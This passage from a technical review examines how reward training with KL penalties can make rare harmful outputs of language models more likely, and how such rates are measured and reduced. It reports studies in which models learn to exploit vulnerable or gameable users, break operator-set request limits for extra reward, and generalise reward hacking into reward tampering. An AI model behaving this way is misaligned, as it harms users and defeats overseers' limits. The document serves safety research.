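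In an online discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one participant expected true reward to be about as heavy-tailed as the error, and argued that the theory predicts almost nothing unless the two are independent. According to another comment, the outcome then depends on how good the outputs with extreme errors are, and there is little reason to expect them to be good. The first objection is a fair criticism of the theorem's predictive power, but it doesn't restore a safety guarantee, which would need another assumption in place of independence.

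Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B. The scores looked approximately normal when Starling scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model and when the Pythia-based model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random sequences were more ambiguous.

Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the paper also used a method designed for finding jailbreaks to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but its log-probability was about $-1340$. A model that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 points higher. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and a light-tailed reward only suggests light-tailed errors.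 But if the result holds, heavy tails don't explain why optimising small reward models makes outputs worse in practice, and dependence between error and quality is the likelier cause.

### A reference policy that only predicts trusted behaviour

The KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives positive probability to an output the reference policy never produces. If the reference policy never produced undesired outputs, the penalty would therefore rule them out, however highly the reward model scored them. In practice, the reference policy is a model that predicts human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can have a small KL divergence from such a model and still behave very differently from the people the model imitates.

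Fine-tuning can make these outputs much more likely partly because the KL divergence isn't symmetric. Training penalizes a predictor heavily for ruling out something people do, but very little for giving a small probability to something they never do. If people never write a certain reply and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence of people's behaviour from the model is only about a millionth of a nat. Reinforcement learning can then raise the reply's probability to 1.2% while the policy's divergence from the model is only 0.1 nats. The policy's divergence from people's behaviour is infinite, because people never write that reply.

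The main theorem concerns an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction. It mixes the predictions of all computer programs and gives a program of $n$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, so simple explanations count for more. The argument considers what this predictor expects after an event that has never occurred before:

1. For every program that predicts people's behaviour, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until the new event, and then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
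2. The longer program needs $\Delta$ extra bits to describe the event, the reward function, the level of reward to aim for and a planning procedure.
3. Both programs fit all past data equally well, so the data can't separate them. The predictor therefore gives the reward-seeking versions at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of its weight.
4. A policy that acts on those versions diverges from the predictor by at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats, over its whole future.

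The bound doesn't depend on how long the policy runs. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

How worrying this is depends on $\Delta$. Cohen and colleagues describe the planning procedure as a small amount of code, but even compact code can take hundreds of bits, which would put the bound in the hundreds of nats. Hundreds of nats is a lot for one answer but little for an agent that acts for months. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, which Cohen and colleagues call the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem there should cause concern about increasingly capable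 predictors.

#### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The original model played a student in a chat, and a copy trained with reinforcement learning played the teacher. A sentiment classifier rewarded the teacher when the student's replies were positive. They designed the teacher so that its divergence from the original model over a 256-token conversation could never exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

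The teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then often said nothing either, and the classifier scored silence as neutral, worth 0.5 each time. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the original model also predicted silence, so continuing it used very little more of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched to single spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the conversation.

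In comparisons of the transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, empty replies were about as frequent for the 10-nat teacher and more frequent for the 20-nat teacher. A low divergence per token can therefore be misleading, because one early change in behaviour that uses much of the budget can determine everything that follows.

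With a KL budget of 10 nats, fine-tuning can make an output certain only if the reference policy gives it a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the model's training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence. If they are right, the model overestimates how often this simple pattern occurs, as the theory predicts. But the experiment doesn't confirm that high-reward behaviour is usually simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward.

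One proposed remedy is a pessimistic predictor. It considers every model of human behaviour that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is among them, any policy within a given KL divergence of this predictor is also within that divergence of actual human behaviour. The predictor's probabilities can add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this predictor for language models.

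### How GRPO amplifies rare rewarded outputs

The choice of update rule affects how quickly a misscored output spreads once the policy has produced it. If one of the $G$ answers in a GRPO group gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the mean is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The standardised advantage of the rewarded answer is therefore

$$\frac{1-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1}.$$

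If $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are rewarded, each rewarded answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. A single rewarded answer gets 2 in a group of five, 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. The advantage falls to 1 when half the answers are rewarded, so the rule reinforces a rewarded behaviour most strongly while it is still rare.

Standardising the advantage also removes the size of the reward gap. Suppose 15 answers get exactly the same score and a misscored one beats them by 0.01 points. Its advantage is 0.0094 before standardisation and 3.9 afterwards, and the standardised value would be the same if it had won by 10 points. In practice, variation in the other answers' scores usually limits this effect. With pass-or-fail rewards, many groups contain identical scores, so there is no such variation to limit it.

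Since GRPO averages over the group, the expected push on a very rare rewarded output is about $\sqrt{G-1}$ times its probability. With plain advantages and a reward gap of 1, the push would be slightly less than the probability itself. Larger groups therefore speed up the spread of any rare output that the reward model scores highly, whether it is a failure or a good answer.

### Does a low starting rate protect a model?

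Theoretical results differ on how much an undesired output's initial rarity protects against it becoming common. At the optimum, the protection grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. Under the plain policy gradient, the time a rewarded undesired output takes to become common grows in proportion to its initial rarity. Experiments on language models suggest that a low measured rate offers much less protection than the policy-gradient result implies.

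In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO, with five answers per prompt, to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. About half the users were "gameable" and gave high ratings to answers that satisfied a short-sighted wish, such as wanting an excuse to drink. The other half rated answers roughly by their real quality. A separate judge model scored how harmful each answer was, and the researchers recorded the largest gap in harm during training between answers to the two kinds of users.

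| Environment | What the model could exploit | Rank correlation between model size and harm gap |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | A therapy chatbot can encourage a harmful habit in users whom its prompt describes as vulnerable | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | A general chatbot can encourage users to take up a harmful habit | +0.81 |
| Political questions | The model can echo the user's political views | +0.72 |

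Larger models were safer in the first environment and less safe in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to resemble Therapy Talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation with size. The correlations approached those of Therapy Talk only when the prompt also described the user as vulnerable and the two groups of users no longer differed in writing style. The researchers conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings, but are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle cues, such as a message in which the user seems to want approval.

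In Therapy Talk, size alone didn't protect models from becoming exploitative. Two 7-billion-parameter base models with no safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no exploitation. This is good evidence that safety training reduces exploitation, although it comes from only two model families and one environment.

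None of the models had to behave badly to raise its reward. In Therapy Talk, some of the highest-scoring answers to gameable users were safe, and asking users questions raised the reward in both advice environments. A model that started out safe could therefore improve its score without becoming harmful, which may be why safety training helped there.

#### Zero in a sample is not zero

The Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started Therapy Talk with a harm gap of zero. The 4-billion model stayed safe for the first half of training, then deteriorated sharply and ended up worse than the two models smaller than it. The 7- and 14-billion models stayed much safer. An evaluation before training, or even halfway through, would not have shown this difference.

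Eshuijs and colleagues also drew 100 samples from each untrained model in each environment. The initial harm gap had no statistically significant correlation with model size, general capability or resistance to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They infer that initial samples can't reveal how susceptible a model is. This test doesn't fully support that inference, because it didn't compare the initial gap with the gap after training. The diverging Qwen models are more direct evidence for it.

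Training can sample a behaviour that an evaluation misses, because it draws more answers. Each run drew about 3,000 answers, half of them for gameable users. A behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand has a 10% chance of appearing in an evaluation of 100 samples, but a 78% chance of appearing at least once in the 1,500 training answers for gameable users. At a probability of one in a million, the chance of it appearing in those 1,500 answers is only 0.15%. Rarity therefore protects a model only if the behaviour is rare compared with the number of samples drawn in training.

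Harm also comes in degrees, so a model can learn to encourage smoking without first happening to produce "go for it". If slightly more approving answers get slightly higher ratings, training can move the model toward encouragement gradually, and every step on the way is a common output. The two-output model omits this gradual route, which probably matters much more for flattery than for something like a nerve-agent recipe.

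A language model played the users in these experiments, and its judgments agreed poorly with those of a second model used as a check. The separate harm judge was more reliable, since its rankings matched those of the three researchers about as well as the researchers' rankings matched each other. The trained models are small and old by current standards, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

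#### When the reward is right about the work

A reward can favour an undesired output even when its measurements are correct. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks that an agent can complete within the rules, although breaking a rule earns more reward than any permitted strategy. In one task, the agent runs computing jobs with the help of an external service, and its instructions limit the number of requests. Nothing blocks extra requests, and each one can produce more real work. The reward measures this work accurately but doesn't account for the limit.

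Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on mixtures of such conflict tasks and ordinary ones, using GRPO with eight attempts per task. A violation counted as profitable only if it provably scored higher than every permitted strategy. The table gives the share of profitable violations in 48 attempts at new tasks with restricted permissions. In the allocation task, the model distributes resources over several periods.

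| Training | Service requests | Resource allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% conflict tasks, early comparison | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| 100% conflict tasks, same amount of training | 81.3% | 37.5% |
| 25% conflict tasks, after 128 updates | 97.9% | 83.3% |
| 100% conflict tasks, last measurement | 95.8% | 68.8% |

Before training, the model committed profitable violations in 12.5% of attempts at the service task, or six in 48. The 25% mixture looked almost harmless in the early comparison, with nine violations in 48 attempts. But diluting the bad incentive only delayed the shortcut, and by 128 updates the model broke the rule in 47 of 48 attempts. This run used 2,048 training attempts, about 500 of them on conflict tasks.

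In another run, where about half the attempts were on conflict tasks, the score for permitted work on the service task rose from 0.834 to 0.990, while profitable violations under restricted permission rose from 6 to 28 out of 48. A developer who checked only the quality of the work would have missed the increase in violations.

On nine service tasks, the untrained model committed no violations in 36 attempts, while the trained model committed profitable ones in 32 of 36. This is a very large increase, but it doesn't show that the starting probability was tiny. Each task had only four attempts before training, and Shen selected these tasks because they showed no violations. A behaviour with a 12.5% chance per attempt would be absent from all four attempts 59% of the time.

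Shen changed the reward by subtracting one point for any attempt that broke a rule, which makes the best permitted strategy optimal if the shortcut's advantage is less than one point. A model trained with this penalty from the start committed no profitable violations in 48 attempts at the service task, and it did more permitted work than the untrained model. Adding the penalty after the model had learned the shortcut helped only partly: violations of any kind, profitable or not, still occurred in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 after continued training without the penalty. These results come from one small model and a few kinds of artificial task, but the rules and incentives are unusually easy to verify.

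### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

Rewarding one kind of failure can also make others more likely, including some that never earned any reward, because outputs share the network's parameters. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the paper found that models which learned to exploit flaws in real training environments also behaved worse in safety evaluations and in realistic tasks where the model acts as an agent. More varied safety training was among the measures that reduced the effect.

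Denison and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar progression. Without further training, models that had learned easy ways to game their reward moved on to more serious ones, such as tampering with the reward itself. Standard safety training didn't prevent this. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that both studies used closed models and disclosed few training details, so it is hard to tell which other models would behave the same way.

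## What do measurements on trained language models show, and how rare a failure can they detect?

Ordinary testing, which samples n outputs and counts the failures, can't rule out failure rates much lower than 1 in n, and errors in judging the outputs often raise that limit. Newer methods can estimate lower rates, but their assumptions are hard to check. Published comparisons of models before and after reward training mostly measure failure rates of several percent or more, on prompts chosen to provoke failures.

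### What a clean test rules out

As with repeated uses, $n$ independent samples contain no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound:

$$p\le1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

If 10,000 samples contain no failures, the failure rate $p$ could still be 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Showing that $p$ is below one in a million takes about 3 million samples with no failures.

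Measuring a failure rate takes more samples than bounding it. Ten failures in 10,000 samples give a 95% confidence interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. If a second test after more training finds five failures in 10,000, the training may not have lowered the rate. If the rate were unchanged, 10 or more of the 15 failures would still fall in the first test about 15% of the time.

The bound applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Taking 100 samples on each of 100 prompts gives 10,000 samples for estimating the average failure rate on those prompts, but only 100 for estimating what fraction of all prompts cause failures. If the model always fails on 2% of all prompts, a random set of 100 will include none of them 13% of the time.

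Sampling temperature also affects which failures a test can detect. Many tests divide the logits by a temperature below 1, which favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, a token with odds of 1 to 1,000 against the most likely one gets odds of 1 to 100,000. A failure that starts with such a token then rarely appears in the test, but users who sample at temperature 1 will still see it.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

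Large tests rely on another model to judge which outputs are harmful. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.001% and this judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. Among a million outputs, it would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and at most 10 real failures. The measured failure rate would be about 0.1%, a hundred times the true rate, and would hardly change if training removed every failure.

Subtracting the judge's false-positive rate works only if that rate is known very precisely. Estimating it to within 0.0005 percentage points (one standard error) would take about 40 million outputs known to be harmless. Having people reread the thousand or so flagged outputs takes much less work. Rereading won't find failures the judge missed, but missing half of them only halves the estimate.

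*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without jailbreaks. Each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests with at least one answer that the judge called harmful. Judge errors could affect these shares a great deal.

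| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. The judge probably made fewer errors, because if false positives were spread evenly over requests, a rate above about one in 50,000 would alone have pushed Olmo-3-7B's share of requests with a flagged answer past the measured 17.9%. False positives at that rate could explain only a small part of the increase for the Llama models, although the judge may err more often on some models' refusals than on others'.

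### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

Importance sampling finds rare failures by sampling from a different distribution $q$, which fails more often, and correcting for the difference:

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[y\in B]\Big].$$

Suppose $p$ is one in a million, and $q$ makes every undesired output 500,000 times as likely, so that half the samples from $q$ are failures. Each failure then gets a weight of 1/500,000, and a thousand samples give an accurate estimate of $p$.

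Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on a related problem where the prompt is random. The model always picks its most likely next token, and the task is to estimate how often a random prompt makes it pick a particular target token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words or Python tokens. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per kind with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method roughly 65,000 samples.

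Two of their methods use importance sampling:

- The token-gradient method calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit. It makes helpful tokens more likely, samples new prompts, recalculates the gradients and repeats.
- The random-walk method changes one token of a prompt at a time and spends more time on prompts where the target's logit is high. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that work only together.

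The other two use activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find a single prompt that triggers the target:

- Quadratic logit decomposition records the model's last hidden vector on ordinary prompts. It splits each vector into a component along a direction that favours the target and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder as if the two were independent. About 65,000 real vectors yield 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.
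- The Gaussian method fits a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and reads the probability off its tail.

The table converts their mean squared error in the logarithm of the probability into a typical factor by which an estimate is off.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
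| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Token gradients | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling was the more accurate approach, but even the best method was typically off by a factor of four or five on tiny models. The token-gradient method was less accurate on deeper models, probably because a linear approximation describes larger models less well.

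Extra samples improve quadratic logit decomposition only up to a point, because the method assumes that the two parts of the vector are independent, and they aren't really. Wu and Hilton still see promise in such methods. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its prompt, nobody could find a prompt that gives a particular hash, but treating the output as random would still give the right probability. Importance sampling would have the same difficulty finding prompts that cause a failure with a secret trigger.

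These figures make the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. They needed the adjustment because some methods often returned zero, for which the main error measure is undefined. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has the true probabilities in a real audit. They propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

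The paper also proposes a new estimator that splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a 10% chance given the one before. The method starts with many hidden vectors, keeps those that come closest to producing the target output, copies and slightly varies them, and then repeats the process with a stricter threshold. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new estimator is also limited by the accuracy of its model of which hidden vectors ordinary prompts produce.

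### Rare failures in complete answers

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of an undesired answer to a fixed prompt:

1. They compare the model's hidden activations on harmful and harmless examples. Adding the difference to the activations, a technique called steering, gives a version of the model that refuses less often.
2. The steered model writes the first tokens of an answer and the original model writes the rest. They can also mix the two models' probabilities. Both steps keep the correction factors from becoming extreme.
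3. They use 10% of the requests to choose the strength of the steering, the point of the switch and the mixture.
4. They draw 1,000 answers to each request, and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one.

The paper estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and the paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

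Much smaller estimates are less trustworthy. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated a probability of $5\times10^{-12}$ for Phi-4. Checking this directly would take hundreds of billions of answers. Importance sampling is correct on average, but if the steered model rarely produces the original model's most common kind of failure, most runs will underestimate the probability.

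In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than a modified one. They generate many answers in parallel, pause every few tokens, and group the unfinished answers by the model's hidden activations and later by a harm score. They then copy answers in sparse groups and drop some in crowded ones. Suppose 95 of 100 unfinished answers look harmless and five look suspicious. The method continues 50 of each kind, weighting each harmless-looking answer by 0.019 and each suspicious one by 0.001, so the groups still count for 95% and 5%. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure, and it is unbiased however the answers are grouped.

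The method was tested on a small story-writing model, with toxic stories counted as failures. For one prompt, a million ordinary samples gave an estimated failure rate of 0.00124%. With 14,336 samples per run, estimates from the best version of the method had a standard deviation of 0.0020%, compared with about 0.0029% for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling would need about twice as many samples to match this, but a single run of the best version is still typically off by more than the failure rate itself. Grouping by the harm score alone did worse than ordinary sampling in this test, as did the method of Angell and colleagues, which had a standard deviation of 0.0037%.

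The paper also reports how close each method's average came to the reference rate, with errors of 1% to 4% for the best versions. These comparisons mean little because the reference rate is based on only about 13 failures and could be off by half.

The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true failure rate in one test from 0.0044% to 0.029%. Their original samples still gave accurate estimates, while methods that had searched for the narrower kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low.

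Dorman and colleagues instead repeatedly cut an answer at a random point and let the model rewrite the rest, favouring answers with a higher score. They correct for this preference afterwards. In the comparison in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), one complete estimate with this method used 128,000 answers.

### From the worst prompts in a test to the worst in deployment

Even if we know $p(x)$ exactly for every test prompt, we do not know how high it will be for the worst prompt in deployment. Jones and colleagues estimate this by extrapolating from the worst test prompts. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p(x))$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should increase linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger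 numbers of prompts.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the worst prompt's failure probability by the same factor. If the worst of 100 prompts fails with probability $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$, the exponent halves with each increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst of 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1}$ for the worst of 100,000.

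For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce the undesired output. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the sampled prompts instead of only the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time.

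The average error was nevertheless 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. The method is therefore usually informative but sometimes badly wrong, and a developer can't tell from a forecast alone whether it is badly wrong.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed without sampling. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled answers and looked for a keyword. Forecasts in that test were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. All the tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, and none extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand.

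Real users may word a request differently from the test set, and the wording can greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to paraphrase 309 of their requests 25 times each. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A test set with only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk.

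### Harm rates before and after RLHF

Isolating the effect of reward training requires comparing the model just before and after that stage. The best-known early figure, which OpenAI reported in 2022, compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 and found that InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful. But InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, and human raters found the supervised model the least toxic of all, possibly because its answers were very short or degenerate. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the reward stage caused the reduction.

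Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) that models trained with RLHF became harder to provoke into harmful answers as they grew larger, while the other types of model they tested did not. These results compare types of model across sizes, so they don't show how $p$ changes during a training run.

### Does training on maths and code preserve safety?

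Much current reward training uses verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks a maths answer or runs code. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), published by Amazon, examines whether such training changes how a model answers harmful requests.

Their theory assumes that each answer follows one of a finite number of paths. A path $r$ has a fixed probability $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a fixed probability $s(r)$ of being safe. The tilted optimum weights each path by $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$, so the share of safe answers to a prompt changes by

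$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}.$$

This is zero if safety and success are statistically independent under the reference policy, as they are for a harmful request when every answer to it gets a reward of zero.

But in that case the theorem implies only that the optimal policy doesn't change the answers to that prompt. It treats each prompt separately, whereas the practical worry is that training on maths changes the answers to harmful requests through shared parameters. Training also ended far from the optimum, since the researchers used penalty coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 and stopped early.

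When independence fails, Cho and colleagues bound the change in safety by the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence, another measure of the distance between two policies. This bound soon becomes uninformative. If a model solves a problem half the time and training reweights its existing answers so that it always succeeds, the divergence is already 1, and the bound allows any change in safety.

Cho and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models trained with verifiable rewards to the models they started from, which isolates the reward stage. They also tested two models trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The test used 1,418 unsafe prompts from five datasets, with 1,000 of the prompts coming from BeaverTails. A judge model classified each answer as harmful or not. The table's last column averages the changes over all 1,418 prompts.

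| Starting model | Further training | Harmful on BeaverTails | Change on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | Rewards, maths | 26.1% → 28.2% | +2.6 points |
| 7B maths model | Rewards, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% → 52.6% | −8.8 |
| 7B maths model | Rewards, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% → 38.0% | −20.4 |
| 7B chat model | Rewards, code | 14.3% → 14.9% | +0.6 |
| 7B chat model | Rewards, maths | 14.3% → 17.1% | +2.3 |
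| 32B chat model | Rewards, maths | 9.9% → 15.7% | +4.0 |
| 32B chat model | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% | +15.2 |
| 32B chat model | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% | +34.3 |

Cho and colleagues report that the harm rate fell by an average of 3.2 points after reward training and rose by an average of 24.8 points after supervised training. They conclude that verifiable rewards maintain safety. However, the fall comes entirely from the two runs that started from the maths model, which already answered most unsafe prompts harmfully. The other four runs raised the harm rate by 2.4 points on average, and all three chat models got worse. For the 32B model, the rise on BeaverTails is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

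The choice of judge also affects the result. A second judge model, which rates harm from 0 to 4, also rated the 32B model as more harmful after training, with its score rising from 1.09 to 1.35. But it rated the 7B chat model as less harmful after training on code, with its score falling from 1.45 to 1.20.

Supervised training reduced safety far more than reward-based training in these tests, but the supervised models also learned more. On a set of difficult competition problems, the two supervised models went from 13.3% correct to 60.0% and 53.3%, while the 32B model trained with rewards reached only 16.7%. The reward-trained model may have lost less safety partly because it changed so little.

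The larger harms that Shen and MacDiarmid and colleagues found are consistent with the theory of Cho and colleagues. In those studies, breaking rules or exploiting flaws earned reward, so safety wasn't independent of success. The results show that a reward can be verifiable without meeting the theory's condition for safety.

These figures provide little information about rare failures. Even the safest models in the study gave harmful answers to several percent of the unsafe prompts. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which hides failures that start with an unlikely token.

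### The missing measurements

Few experiments track $p$ through a whole training run, and fewer still do so with different learning rates or starting models, although the theory makes its clearest predictions about these. The exact measurement by Zhao and colleagues in a toy setting is an exception. Eshuijs and colleagues tracked harm during training and compared starting models, but the harm was frequent enough for ordinary sampling to detect.

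One obstacle is the number of samples needed. Testing twenty checkpoints for each combination of three learning rates and three starting models takes 180 measurements. Bounding $p$ at one in a million requires 3 million samples with no failures for each measurement, or 540 million answers in total.

Importance sampling could greatly reduce the computation such a study needs. Its formula needs only answers from some distribution $q$ and their probabilities under the policy of interest. Researchers could therefore collect and judge one set of harmful answers, then compute how likely each checkpoint is to write them. The estimates would be least reliable for checkpoints that had developed a kind of failure missing from the original set.

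## Which changes to training lower the probability further, and what do they cost?

Ordinary reward training raises the average reward and lowers the undesired probability $p$ only as a side effect. Developers can instead put more weight on the worst outputs, train a second model to find rare failures, limit the average harm, or keep the policy close to a safer reference. These methods require extra computation and usually reduce the average reward. Researchers have tested them on small models, at failure rates high enough for ordinary sampling to detect.

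### Average reward, the worst outputs and the failure rate

Suppose a developer must choose among three models, and any harmful output scores −10. The brilliant model's acceptable answers score 1, but 0.1% of its outputs are harmful. The steady model's acceptable answers score 0.9, and 0.01% of its outputs are harmful. The rambling model never writes anything harmful, but 5% of its outputs are nonsense that scores −1, and the rest score 0.9.

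| Model | Average reward | Average of the worst 1% | Undesired probability | Average transformed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | **0.99** | −0.10 | 0.1% | 0.77 |
| Steady | 0.90 | **0.79** | 0.01% | **0.87** |
| Rambling | 0.81 | −1.00 | **0** | 0.80 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score of the worst fraction of outcomes. At 1%, the steady model has the best CVaR, because the average includes harmless nonsense as well as harmful outputs. At 0.01%, the rambling model would have the best CVaR, because the worst 0.01% of the other two models' outputs all score −10.

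The last column uses a reward transformation, which replaces each reward before training with

$$r'(y)=r(y)-c\,e^{-b\,r(y)},$$

where $c$ and $b$ are positive constants. High scores hardly change, while low scores fall exponentially. With $c=0.01$ and $b=1$, a score of 1 becomes 0.996 and a score of −10 becomes −230. The average transformed reward then favours the steady model, and with $c=0.1$ it would favour the rambling one. The constants therefore determine how much ordinary quality the developer gives up for fewer failures.

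### Heavier penalties still need failures to act on

To raise the CVaR for a worst fraction $a$, training can follow the gradient

$$\frac1a\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-\eta)\,\mathbf{1}[r(y)<\eta]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the score that a fraction $a$ of outputs fall below. The update pushes each of these outputs down in proportion to its distance below $\eta$ and ignores all the others. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a simple version throws away most of its samples. If $a$ is 0.01%, it uses one sample in 10,000.

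With a larger fraction, training wastes fewer samples but targets failures less precisely. If $p$ is one in a million and $a$ is 1%, only one in 10,000 of the outputs that training makes less likely is a failure.

In the two-output model, where the good output scores 1 and the undesired one 0, the CVaR over the worst fraction $a$ of outputs is $1-p/a$ when $p$, the probability of the undesired output, is below $a$. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $1/a$. Training on the worst 1% therefore makes the gradient a hundred times larger, but the policy still has to sample a failure before training changes it much. If $p$ is above $a$, every output in the worst fraction is the same failure with the same score, so the gradient vanishes.

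A reward transformation has the same weakness because it changes the penalty for a failure but not how often the policy produces one. Standardising advantages can also cancel the transformation's effect. If all the other outputs have equal scores, a single failure gets the same advantage whether it scores −10 or −230.

### How RePULSe finds low-scoring outputs

RePULSe, the method of Zhao and colleagues that kept lowering $p$ in the two-token experiment, addresses the shortage of failures with a second language model. It starts from a target distribution

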